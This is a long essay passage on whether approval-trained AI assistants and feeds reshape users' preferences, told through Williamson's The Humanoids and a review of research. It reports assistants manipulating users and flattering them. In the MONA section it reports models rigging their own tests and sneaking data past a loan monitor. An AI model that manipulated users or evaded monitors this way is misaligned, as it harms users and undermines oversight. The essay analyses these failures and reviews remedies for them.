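Other experiments show that assistants can influence people. As Shen and colleagues report, Sabour and colleagues (2025) found that people moved towards harmful financial and emotional choices after talking to an assistant with a hidden objective. An assistant given only the objective was nearly as effective as one also given explicit psychological strategies. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that advice from an AI could durably change people's beliefs. Some experiments found a clear advantage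 to tailoring messages to individuals, but another found little or no advantage over a persuasive generic message.

In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025), which Sharma and colleagues summarise, talking to a sycophantic assistant made people involved in real conflicts less willing to repair the relationship. The participants may have no longer wanted to make up, which would be a change in preference, or the assistant may have convinced them that they were in the right, which would be a change in belief.

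### Weeks with a chatbot

An assistant that makes people need it more could get more use without making them happier. Randomised trials so far provide some evidence of dependence and little evidence of lasting benefit. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (Fang and colleagues, 2025), the type of conversation and whether the chatbot used text or a voice affected how emotionally dependent people became. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people who trusted the chatbot or felt socially drawn to it at the start became more dependent.

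In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its user. They randomly assigned people to versions that sought or avoided one, and tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions. The researchers set the AI's behaviour themselves, so the trial can show how a relationship-seeking assistant affects people, but not whether training on approval would produce one. Sharma and colleagues report that the trial found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social health. A trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice, also found no such benefit.

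A smaller trial gives reason to be cautious about calling AI companions addictive. It assigned 183 people to either chat daily with a companion or play word games for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. People can return to an activity out of habit without enjoying it more, so frequent use alone doesn't show whether they like an assistant or have only come to want it.

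Some people report both contentment and dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that sorted users of companion chatbots into types, including "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than others but had more problematic use. They somewhat resemble people on euphoride, but sorting users into types can't show that the chatbot made them that way. It might have helped lonely people become less lonely, or people who were already contented might have been freer to spend hours on it.

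Longer studies have the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, only 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. According to its subtitle, sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. But people may well turn to a chatbot because their friends have drifted away.

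### Weeks without one

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and practical tasks. Software blocked more than 30 assistants during the assigned period.

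Those who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others, and their in-person meetings with people increased by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the others. They didn't work noticeably shorter or longer hours. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an assistant. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had had their accounts longer, but didn't depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. Their mood and broader well-being didn't change significantly.

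These people had apparently been seeing less of others because the assistant answered questions that would otherwise have started conversations. They seem to have still wanted company, since they went back to it when the assistant was gone. By contrast, blocking the humanoids for two weeks would not have restored Ruth's interest in the observatory.

The groups still differed two weeks after the trial. Among the 442 people who answered a further survey, those who had given up AI for longer were less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and said they were using AI less. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, actual use didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the lower reported use may not mean that people wanted AI less. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI. Everyone in the trial had been willing to give it up for $40 a week, so the people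 who depend on it most may not have taken part.

### The missing experiment

To identify a deployed assistant that works like euphoride, researchers would need to know what its users wanted beforehand, then show that the assistant changed what they wanted and that its training rewarded the change. Williams and colleagues could trace the reward, but only with simulated people. The trials on real people measured beliefs, loneliness and dependence, but none tested whether a company's training had rewarded an assistant for affecting them.

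Records of how people use an assistant may not be enough to show whether it has changed them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified model that someone who consistently misperceives results can make exactly the same choices as an unbiased person whose circumstances are different. Joan's growing use of an assistant could likewise mean that she has changed, or that the assistant has become better at editing stories.

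A company could test this by training two versions of an assistant for several months, each with its own regular users. One version would learn from its regular users' ratings. The other would learn only from the ratings of people who had never used it before, so changing its regular users couldn't increase its reward. At the end, both groups of regular users would rate the same set of unfamiliar replies and again answer the questions they had answered at the start about what they wanted. If the first group had become easier to please and the second hadn't, training on the first group's ratings would be the most likely cause.

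No company appears to have published such a comparison. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly deploying their own models to real users would have been very costly and might have been unethical. A longer trial would make the ethical problem worse, because it could succeed only by changing some participants in ways they hadn't chosen.

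## Whose verdict counts once a person has been changed?

By the end of *The Humanoids*, Clay Forester approves of the robots he has spent most of the book trying to stop. He tries several times to attack their new brain but fails, then finds that his psychic powers won't work for destructive purposes. Mansfield, the robots' inventor, kindly explains why he should give up. Forester isn't convinced, so the humanoids alter his mind against his will. When he wakes, thirty years have passed and he no longer sees any reason to resist. Mark White, who led the rebels, joins him and is just as enthusiastic.

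If asked about the humanoids now, Forester would praise them sincerely, and unlike Ruth in the toy room, he can hold an adult conversation. The Forester of thirty years earlier would have been appalled. Deciding whether the humanoids did him good means choosing between his earlier judgment and his present one.

### An ending that readers couldn't agree on

Williamson meant the ending as a tragedy. *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991) records conversations from the mid-1980s in which he described his original plan. The humanoids were to acquire psychic powers themselves and use them to brainwash everybody, and the last scenes would be shown through the eyes of brainwashed people who thought they were happy. He considered the published ending ambiguous and unsatisfactory, and said that perhaps fifty newspapers had reviewed the book and no two reviewers had read the ending the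 same way.

He was recalling reviews from more than thirty years before, and among fifty reviewers some must have agreed. But McCaffery's question supports him. McCaffery, who had studied Williamson's work closely, asked where the idea of defeating the robots with psychic powers had come from, even though the robots win in the novel. Williamson answered that it came from John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, who had become interested in experiments on psychic powers at Duke University and suggested that Williamson read about them. Readers expect a hero who discovers such powers to win, which may be one reason some of them thought he did.

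The plan also had a difficulty, because if the brainwashing is complete, no character is left who can call it a tragedy. The final chapter then reads much as it would if the humanoids had been right all along and Forester had come to his senses. Readers have to base their objection on the earlier chapters, in which Forester still objected too.

Someone, probably the editor, wrote in a blurb for the first magazine instalment of Williamson's *And Searching Mind* (1948) that the robots had stopped all human striving and that this was "precisely what man needed", though he hated it. This claim doesn't depend on Forester's later approval. If idleness is what people need, it would be good for Forester even if he hated the humanoids for the rest of his life.

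Later readers still disagree. One reviewer on the book site Worlds Without End thinks Forester may have woken from a delusional hatred, or the humanoids may have wiped his mind. Another reviewer there finds the ending "a bit of a mess", partly deliberate and partly confused about its politics. Williamson tried to work out an alternative in his 1980 sequel, but Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoid Touch by Jack Williamson* describes that ending, too, as ambiguously happy. The sequel's ending leaves readers to decide whether a drugged, artificial bliss is better than a life of unaided struggle.

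Ruth ought to be the best witness in the novel, because she eventually recovers her mind and so has lived both on and off euphoride. After recovering, she leaves Forester for Ironsmith, the humanoids' ally. Her choice could mean that the drug did her no lasting harm, or that the humanoids changed more than they put back. In the serial's opening pages, a sergeant at the observatory gate recalls that Ruth had been going around with Ironsmith before she married Forester, who was then too busy to spend much time with her. She may simply be returning to an old attachment. But she had also once preferred Forester to Ironsmith, when no machine was tampering with her. Her word alone, however sincere, can't settle which explanation is right.

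### Three ways to score the same change

The dispute about Forester also applies to Joan, whose feed can leave her with broad tastes (state N) or give her a taste for celebrity quarrels (state C). Suppose the feed shows her ten items, and in C she would click on only one varied item in ten. The expected clicks then depend on whether the items are scored by her preferences in N or in C.

| Preferences used for scoring | Leaving Joan alone | Changing her |
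|---|---|---|
| The ones she started with | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| The ones she has at each step | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| The ones she has after the change | 1.0 | 9.0 |

People can accept all six numbers and still disagree about what the feed should do. The original Joan considers a feed full of quarrels poor, but the changed Joan would have found the varied feed nearly worthless and might well be grateful. Williamson's intended tragedy matches the first row, and Forester's contentment on waking matches the third.

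The compromise in the middle row is less fair than it looks, because the feed can give more of the judging to the Joan who favors it. Each Joan judges only the items she herself sees, and the feed controls how many that is. If it shows a quarrel first, the original Joan judges one item and the changed Joan judges nine.

### A model of a person who can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* builds a general model of such cases. The usual model in reinforcement learning has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores what happens. The paper adds a set of "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ covers everything about a person that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs, and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the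 person from one θ to another. Given the current state s, cognitive state θ, and action a, the rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′.

The paper calls a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach. Joan's case is ambiguous because the best feed differs between the first and third rows of her table. If every possible Joan preferred varied items, a designer could choose them without deciding which Joan's preferences should count.

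The researchers assume that the designer knows every possible version of the person and exactly how each action would change her. Real designers would have to estimate all of this. The assumption strengthens the paper's conclusion, because even a designer with complete knowledge would have to decide which version of her to satisfy.

Bob hates conspiracy theories until he sees one, and his enthusiasm afterwards seems an obviously bad guide to how well the system has served him. The paper gives another story, with the same mathematics, that can reverse this intuition. Suppose the first item is a swimming lesson. Bob dreads it just as much, but afterwards he loves every lesson. The scores are the same, yet most people would now trust the later Bob. A formula that uses only the scores therefore can't distinguish a good influence from a bad one.

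### Eight standards and their faults

The paper compares eight standards for choosing a policy. They differ mainly in which version of the person judges each step. They give these results when applied to Joan over ten items.

| Standard | Who judges each item | What the feed does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Joan as she is when she sees it | Changes her (8.4 against 5.0) |
| Final reward | Joan as she is at the end | Changes her (9.0 against 5.0) |
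| Initial reward | Joan as she was at the start | Leaves her alone (5.0 against 3.0) |
| Natural shifts | Joan as she would have been without the feed | Leaves her alone, if she would have stayed in N |
| Constrained real-time | Joan as she is, but the feed mustn't alter how she develops | Leaves her alone, if she would have stayed in N |
| Myopic reward | Joan as she is, counting one item only | Leaves her alone (0.5 against 0.3) |
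| Privileged reward | Whichever Joan the designer picks | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Joan, each with a veto | Depends on what she would do without the feed |

Final reward judges a system by what people think after it has changed them, which gives it the most freedom to change them. The standard is appealing because people often understand an experience better afterwards. But it ignores what they thought beforehand, so even a system that took only one step would turn Bob into a believer, because Bob would judge the result as a believer. The paper compares this standard to the usual training of assistants, in which people rate replies after reading them. A reply can therefore influence its own rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

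Initial reward can still trap people, though it seems safer because the system gains nothing by trying to change past preferences. If the company first measures Joan's preferences after a year of quarrels, the "initial" Joan is already in C. The feed will then keep showing her quarrels, and if her tastes start to broaden, it will have a reason to narrow them again. In the paper's example, Charlie at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that serves his initial preferences would encourage those patterns even if he was bound to question them later. Measuring again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because a person who has settled into the new preferences would confirm them each time.

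An assistant that maximizes initial reward can also push someone away from the preferences it is meant to serve. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never tries. An assistant that serves his original ambition urges him into poetry, and once he is a poet he hates it, losing 10 points per step by his new preferences. The assistant keeps him at it anyway, because it counts only the score under his original preferences.

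Two of the standards use the life a person would have led without the system. The natural-shifts standard scores each step by the preferences she would have had by then, so it allows for ordinary growing up. But it leaves no room to improve on that course, and it doesn't help Derek, who without the assistant would have kept wanting to be a poet. The constrained standard is stricter, because it requires her preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. That would have protected Ruth from euphoride, but it would also stop a tutoring program from giving a child a love of mathematics. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy this standard favours is to do nothing.

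Myopic reward removes only the incentive to act for the sake of later reward. If quarrels earned 0.55 on first showing, as in one version of Joan's case, a system trained this way would change her. Myopic reward also makes a system worse at anything that needs planning, such as teaching.

Privileged reward works well if the designer picks a good judge, but the hard part is picking one. The magazine's blurb picked a judge who knew what humanity needed and didn't care what it wanted. A more attractive candidate is the person someone would like to be. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines how people's moral preferences vary over time, suggests that users would trust an AI more if it followed the preferences they regard as ideal. But people may never become their ideal selves, and the eight-way comparison leaves out unreachable selves because including them would require further judgements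 about what is good for people.

### Giving every self a veto

The last standard, ParetoUD, is the researchers' own. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which a policy has if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass, the designer looks for one that is "Pareto efficient", meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. This standard permits influence that every version welcomes, so a language course might pass if both the beginner and the fluent speaker are glad of it.

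The drawback is that a single objection can block any action. The two versions of Bob disagree so sharply that the system may do nothing. The researchers suggest that when no action passes, a company should consider whether to build the system at all.

Joan's case shows that the veto can also be too weak. Suppose that without the feed she would read the same varied items in a newspaper. The original Joan would then veto a feed of quarrels, because it would score 3.0 for her instead of 5.0. But suppose she would otherwise read nothing, which scores zero. Both the original and the changed Joan click on at least some items of each kind, so both feeds beat zero and neither Joan vetoes anything. Each feed is also Pareto efficient, since one is best for the original Joan and the other for the changed one. ParetoUD would then allow the company to change her. She might object strongly to becoming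 someone who reads only about quarrels, but a count of clicks doesn't measure that objection.

The researchers conclude that a fully satisfactory standard may not exist. Designers have to choose between systems that rarely act and systems that rely on someone's judgement of which influences are acceptable. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another without a theory of which self to serve. A good teacher does this, for example, but she doesn't adjust her lessons after every reaction to find what raises her rating, and she would probably notice if a pupil lost interest in everything except her class.

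### Sour grapes

Most of these standards compare a person's earlier and later preferences regardless of how the later ones arose. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined how preferences arise. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used such "adaptive preferences", which adjust to what is available without the person noticing, to criticise the idea that an arrangement is good if it satisfies people's wants.

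1. People sometimes stop wanting a thing because they can't have it.
2. In those cases, the arrangement that keeps the thing from them also causes them not to want it.
3. If an arrangement produces contentment with itself in this way, the contentment is no evidence that the arrangement is good.
4. So the fact that such people are satisfied doesn't show that the arrangement serves them well.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the case of the six technicians at Starmont makes plausible. If the humanoids had forbidden music instead of closing the men's project, and had drugged everyone who missed it, those people would have been equally content. The drug produces the same happy report whatever the humanoids take away, so the report isn't evidence that closing the project was right.

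The fox changes his own mind after bad luck, but the humanoids choose what the technicians will stop wanting. The humanoids can therefore remove whichever wants are inconvenient to them.

The objection to Elster's argument is that later approval sometimes counts. A boy who would rather be outside may be forced to learn to read and be glad of it at twenty. A woman with severe depression may want only to be left alone, then recover and thank the relatives who kept calling the doctor. Both approve of a process that helped produce their approval, but every preference has causes. If this cause were enough to disqualify their approval, most people's satisfaction with how they were brought up would not count either.

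Unlike Forester, the people in these cases could have disapproved if the change had been bad for them, so their approval is informative. The boy might have found books dull, just as many adults still resent their piano lessons. The recovered patient remembers both the illness and the treatment, and she can say that the side effects weren't worth it, as some patients do. The humanoids removed the feelings that had made Forester object, so he would have approved afterwards whether or not they had been right.

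This answer leaves some hard cases. A strict religious community may teach its children to read and argue, and still find that nearly all of them grow up to approve of it. The approval rate can't settle whether their approval should count, because nearly everyone who learns to read is also glad they did. Someone has to look at how the approval came about, which may mean asking whether the children met people who lived differently and what happened to those who doubted.

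*Moral Change or Noise?* takes a similar position on the feedback that developers collect from people. It distinguishes "legitimate" changes in moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which developers might want to ignore. The AI should follow someone's later answers if they changed because she formed a considered view, but her earlier answers may be the better guide if they changed because she no longer weighs all the information in front of her. The answers may look the same in both cases, so a developer has to understand why they changed.

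### Preferences about being changed

Meta-preferences are one way to let a person decide for herself which changes are legitimate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to forget that instruction and order her fast food. Her first instruction was a meta-preference because it concerned how the assistant should treat her own future wants. The assistant must now either overrule her current request or leave her with no way to bind herself.

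In a second version, training rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. Alice eats badly, feels fine about it and approves of what the assistant has done. Unlike in the first version, where nothing suggests that the assistant caused Alice's change of heart, here it did so against her explicit wishes. A record of her meta-preference would let an outsider see that something had gone wrong.

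The paper's model can't directly express this because its reward functions score events, not changes from one set of preferences to another. The researchers suggest that scoring those changes too might capture autonomy better.

The original Joan could impose a penalty on the feed for moving her to C. Over ten items, the feed gains 3.4 clicks by changing her, so a penalty of 4 would protect her. Over a hundred items it gains 39.4, so the same penalty would no longer deter it. The gain grows by 0.4 with each further item, so it eventually exceeds any fixed penalty. Only an outright prohibition would protect her over any number of items.

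Even a prohibition fails if the feed can change the meta-preference behind it. Suppose the feed spends a month showing Joan cheerful articles about how silly it is to worry about what you read. By the end she has stopped objecting to changes in her tastes, so the prohibition lapses and the quarrels can begin. She could also have a preference about that change, but the feed could influence it too, and the same is true of any further level.

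A designer could avoid this by using only the meta-preferences that Joan had before she started using the feed. But that brings back the problem with initial reward. A teenager in a strict community may sincerely wish never to doubt its teachings, and be glad ten years later that she did. Alice's rule about food might have come from an unhealthy obsession that she has since got over. A person's views on how she should change can improve with experience like any other views, and a system that froze them would prevent that.

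Kanwal and Tran suggest a rule that limits how much a system may change a person's preferences, without ranking one set of preferences above another. Their "bounded influence" rule compares how the preferences are expected to develop under the system with how they would develop under a reference policy. It caps the total difference over the whole period at *B* and the shift at any one step at δmax. If *B* were zero, the rule would come close to the constrained standard, which forbids all influence. A larger *B* leaves room for a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

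A limit on speed would stop euphoride and a feed that could move Joan to C with a single item. It would do less to stop a feed that made the same change over two years, if the total change stayed within the budget. The limit might also block a treatment that worked quickly. Kanwal and Tran are mainly concerned about large or rapid shifts that leave people worse off, but identifying those shifts requires a standard for what counts as worse, which a size limit doesn't provide. They also note that the right comparison depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. A ten-year-old's tastes should probably change more in a year than her grandmother's.

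### Ruth, the technicians and a patient

Doctors and teachers change people without first settling whether the earlier or the later self has authority. They rely partly on questions about how the change happens and what it leaves intact. Four such questions apply to euphoride: whether the person agreed beforehand, whether she can undo the change, whether she can still judge it, and whether someone could have removed the cause of her distress instead.

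They give different answers for Ruth, for the technicians, and for a patient who asks a doctor to treat the depression she has had since her husband died.

| Question | Ruth | The technicians | The patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person agree? | No | Apparently not | Yes |
| Can the person undo it? | Not by herself | Not by themselves | She can stop the treatment, though some effects may last |
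| Can the person still judge it? | No | Not the closure, which they have forgotten | Yes |
| Could someone have removed the cause? | Partly | Yes | No |

Agreement is the most familiar requirement, but it isn't necessary. Parents send children to school without it, and doctors sometimes treat people who are too confused to give it. Agreement also isn't enough, because a system that can change what people want may also be able to change what they agree to. Joan would have agreed to quarrels after her month of cheerful articles. Her agreement would mean more if she gave it before the influence started and knew what the feed was likely to do to her.

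Ruth's recovery shows that the effects of euphoride are at least partly reversible. This didn't help her in the toy room, because she didn't know her memory was missing and so couldn't want it back. For reversibility to protect someone, she has to be able to start the reversal herself, or leave the decision to a person she chose before the change. Turning off the cause may also leave its effects in place, as when people on X switch off the algorithm but still follow the accounts it led them to. Some losses can't be reversed at all, such as the thirty years that Forester missed.

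The third question is the most important of the four, because a person who can still judge a change can complain about it, look for a remedy and warn others. Judging a change takes more than intelligence. The technicians may be as clever as ever (the humanoid reports only that they seem happy), but they have forgotten their project, so they can't say whether closing it was a mistake. A grieving man who ordered euphoride for himself would pass the first test but fail this one.

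Forester is harder to classify. He can talk and reason, and he knows that the humanoids have altered him, but he has lost his anger. If the anger was a delusion, he now judges better than he did before, like someone whose fever has gone down. But much of it was about what the humanoids did to his wife, and if it was a fair response to that, losing it has made him a worse judge of them, even if he can still recite every fact. Disagreement about the novel's ending is largely about whether his anger was justified.

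The fourth question counts most heavily against the humanoids in the case of the technicians, who might have been content with other work they cared about. Ruth's case is mixed, because going back to work would not have ended her fear of growing old.

The patient's doctor can't bring back her husband and so can treat only her distress. If a job with impossible hours had made her ill instead, a good doctor would ask about the job before writing a prescription. She might still want the tablets, because she needs the wages and can't leave yet. She would then be choosing for herself to change how she felt instead of her circumstances, and she could reconsider later. But if her employer put the tablets in the office coffee, he would be treating distress that he had caused and was profiting from, much as the humanoids do at Starmont.

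The fourth question fits Joan's case poorly. She wasn't unhappy before, so relieving suffering can't justify how her feed changed her. She signed up to read about gardening, music and the local news, and she ended up wanting something else.

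## Can designers remove the incentive?

A designer who can't decide which version of Joan should judge a feed might still avoid rewarding the feed for changing her. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but nearly all their tests have used simulated people or no people.

### Looking less far ahead

The simplest remedy is to make the system myopic. A feed that counts only the next click shows Joan a varied item, which gets 0.5 clicks, rather than a first quarrel, which gets 0.3, so she stays in state N. Its designer doesn't need to know how her tastes change.

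A horizon of several items can also be short enough to remove the incentive. Suppose it takes five quarrels to move Joan to state C, where she wants more of them. If training scores the feed over four items at a time, the scoring stops before the change is complete, so training never rewards the feed for the clicks that follow it. If training scores the feed over seven items, the feed can complete the change, but it gets 3.3 clicks instead of the 3.5 it would get by leaving Joan as she is, because too few items remain after the change to make up the difference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes both effects.

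Shortening an AI's planning horizon doesn't remove the incentive when changing the person satisfies the objective immediately, as euphoride probably does. The humanoids find Ruth crying at night, and the drug stops the crying. A humanoid that cared only about the next few hours would still have a reason to give it to her. A short horizon would have been more likely to prevent the free trials in Underhill's town, because the humanoids did a lot of housework there before they controlled anything.

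A short horizon also rules out good influence. A gardening course might have a dull first lesson that earns 0.3 clicks and later lessons that each earn 0.9 because Joan has begun to enjoy the subject. The quarrels follow the same pattern of clicks, so a myopic feed shows her neither the quarrels nor the course.

### Approval in place of later rewards

A human editor could tell the gardening course from the quarrels. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that keeps the short horizon and relies on an overseer like this editor for foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus all later rewards that follow from it. MONA scores it by *I* + *A*, where *I* is the immediate reward and *A* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future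 prospects.

Suppose the editor adds 0.4 to the score of the first gardening lesson, subtracts 0.4 from the score of a quarrel and leaves varied items unchanged. The lesson now scores 0.7, a varied item 0.5 and a quarrel −0.1. The feed teaches Joan gardening because the editor expects it to do her good, and the clicks she will make once she likes gardening don't affect the scores.

The incentive can return if the editor bases his approval on what happened after earlier recommendations. If he studied last month's figures, he might notice that people who saw a quarrel clicked more for weeks, and start approving quarrels. His approval would then bring the later rewards back into the score. Farquhar and colleagues report that in their experiments, the harmful plans could return when approval depended on outcomes, even though the training was still myopic.

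MONA was tested in three artificial settings, without real users. In one, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that a trivial program could pass. The model's first step had lowered the standard for its second, much as a feed changes how Joan will judge its later items. The model trained with MONA scored worse on its own tests but much better on a separate set of good ones. In the other settings, MONA prevented a model from learning to sneak an applicant's nationality past a monitor in a loan decision, and a simulated agent from learning to block a camera so that it could score twice, as both did under ordinary training.

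Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win approval for its current action, for instance by making the overseer believe that the action will turn out well. The method therefore can't prevent sycophancy, in which a single flattering reply earns a high rating immediately. It also misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, so the researchers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. They presented it as preparation for far more capable systems.

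Whether this would have saved Ruth depends on who the overseer was. The brain on Wing IV would have approved of euphoride, but Claypool would have refused it, at least until a humanoid described the drug in a way he liked.

### Showing people the consequences first

People usually rate an assistant's advice before they know how it worked out. *RLHS* (2025) has them rate it after seeing a simulation of what would follow. Suppose Joan asks which camera to buy, and the assistant recommends one that lacks a feature she needs. She might rate the reply highly if asked right away, but she probably won't if she first sees a simulated future in which the camera arrives and disappoints her.

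Only this method, of those covered here, has results from real people. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with human participants, an assistant trained this way served people's interests significantly better than one trained on immediate feedback, and people remained highly satisfied. This is evidence that the method reduces misleading advice, but it doesn't show how the method would affect regular users whose tastes might change over months.

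Simulated consequences have an advantage over real ones when the advice can change the person. If Ruth rated euphoride after a month on it, she would be in the toy room, presumably pleased with the blocks. If she instead watched a film simulating that month before taking the drug, she would still have the preferences she had when she chose paintings for her husband, and she would very likely be horrified.

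But the film has to include the right scenes. A humanoid could truthfully show a smiling woman who will live three times as long, and leave out the moment when she struggles to remember her husband's name. Some bad influence also has no visible consequence to film. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to talk people out of travelling, and a film of someone contentedly staying at home would show nothing wrong. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long, complicated chains of cause and effect.

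### Forecasting a preference shift

Before releasing a new recommender, a company could also predict how it would change people. Carroll and colleagues developed a way to do this using records that companies already keep of what each user saw and chose.

Those records don't contain the user's preferences, so a neural network has to infer them. It takes her history and produces a set of possible preferences with a probability for each. A formula converts these into a prediction of what she will choose from the next list, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices people made.

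The researchers have to assume a formula for how people choose. In theirs, the chance of choosing an item rises exponentially with how well it matches the person's tastes. In its simplest form, a viewer who values a gardening video at 3 and a quarrel at 1 would pick gardening about seven times as often if both were equally available. Real people may not choose this way, but when the researchers deliberately used a wrong formula, the preferences they inferred were still fairly accurate. A poor formula also tended to predict choices less well, which a company could notice without knowing anyone's true preferences.

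To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the company has it choose a list for a simulated user and has the network predict her choice. The company adds that choice to her history and repeats the process, so that her inferred preferences develop as they might under the new system. The network's predictions are reliable only if the old records come from varied recommenders. Records of people who have only ever seen gardening videos are little help in predicting how videos of quarrels would change them.

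A recommender may already have changed its existing users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe a second kind of forecast, which estimates what a user's preferences were when she joined and how they would have developed under a different recommender. A company that forecast only from today would treat the tastes its old system had produced as the baseline.

### Penalising departures from "safe shifts"

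Predicting how a user's preferences will change doesn't settle which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few changes they are willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat any large departure from these as suspect, so they don't have to define bad changes. The two they use are no change from the user's initial preferences and the change she would undergo if she saw random items. They would prefer to know how her preferences would develop if she could see everything available and take it in, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

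The researchers then scored each chosen item against three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at that moment, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had if she had been shown random items. If a recommender changes people until they like what it offers, the first score will be high and the other two low. The researchers trained the penalised recommender to maximise the sum of all three scores.

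They tested this on simulated users who all began with similar tastes. They made users with certain other tastes choose more predictably, so that a recommender could raise engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table gives average totals over a session of ten choices, measured with full knowledge of the users' preferences.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random items | Sum |
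|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender had the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper describes this reduction as slight, though a company might disagree.

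The penalty also worked better with a long horizon than with a short one. A long-term recommender can plan to keep people close to the safe shifts, while a myopic one optimises the penalised score one item at a time and produces somewhat arbitrary changes. So a designer who trusts the penalty has a reason to lengthen the horizon, even though the simplest remedy is to shorten it.

Those results come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company wouldn't want to train an untested system on its customers, so the researchers also trained recommenders entirely inside the learned model. The penalised one did nearly as well, with a sum of 15.52.

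The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender trained inside it, but the true sum was 3.36. It also estimated that this recommender would score 1.48 by the preferences users would have had after random items, but the true score was −1.83. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so a company could use it to choose between two systems but shouldn't rely on it to certify that either is harmless.

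### How large the penalty must be

The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. No single fixed penalty for moving Joan from N to C removes the incentive for every number of items, because changing her gains the feed 3.4 clicks over ten items but 39.4 over a hundred.

Carroll and colleagues avoid this difficulty by applying their penalty at every step. Once Joan is in C, she values each quarrel at 0.9, but her original self would have valued it at 0.3. The gap of 0.6 counts against the feed every time it shows her a quarrel, which adds up to 5.4 over ten items and 59.4 over a hundred. The penalty therefore grows with the gain from changing her, and it outweighs that gain at every horizon if the designer multiplies it by any weight above two thirds.

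Their method of adding three scores with equal weight only just protects Joan. If she would have stayed in N after seeing random items, then over ten items, varied items score 5.0 + 5.0 + 5.0 = 15.0 and quarrels score 8.4 + 3.0 + 3.0 = 14.4. Over a hundred items, the totals are 150.0 and 149.4. If the changed Joan clicked on 95% of quarrels instead of 90%, changing her would score higher over any horizon of fourteen items or more. Enough engagement can always outweigh a penalty that is added to it, so this kind of penalty gives the least protection to the people whom a system could make most enthusiastic.

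Euphoride would be a severe test of such a penalty because it makes people so content. A day spent stacking soft blocks is worth almost nothing by the wishes Ruth had before the drug, so the penalty would count against the humanoids every day. It would stop them only if they gave her old wishes enough weight against her new delight. They would also have needed to predict the drug's effects before the first patient took it, with no records to learn from.

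Ashton and Franklin object that the penalty also discourages changes people would welcome. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. The penalty would discourage a recommender from gradually teaching him to enjoy them, because that would move him away from his initial preferences. They suggest that a recommender able to forecast a change could describe it to the user and ask whether she wants it, though they accept that it might then try to influence her answer. Carroll and colleagues' forecasts could supply such a description if they were more accurate than the one that gave 1.48 when the true value was −1.83.

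### Giving no credit for the change

A penalty offsets the incentive to change people but leaves it in place. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* instead removes the credit that creates the incentive. The designer marks part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. The system then earns credit for the effects of its actions, except those that come through the delicate part.

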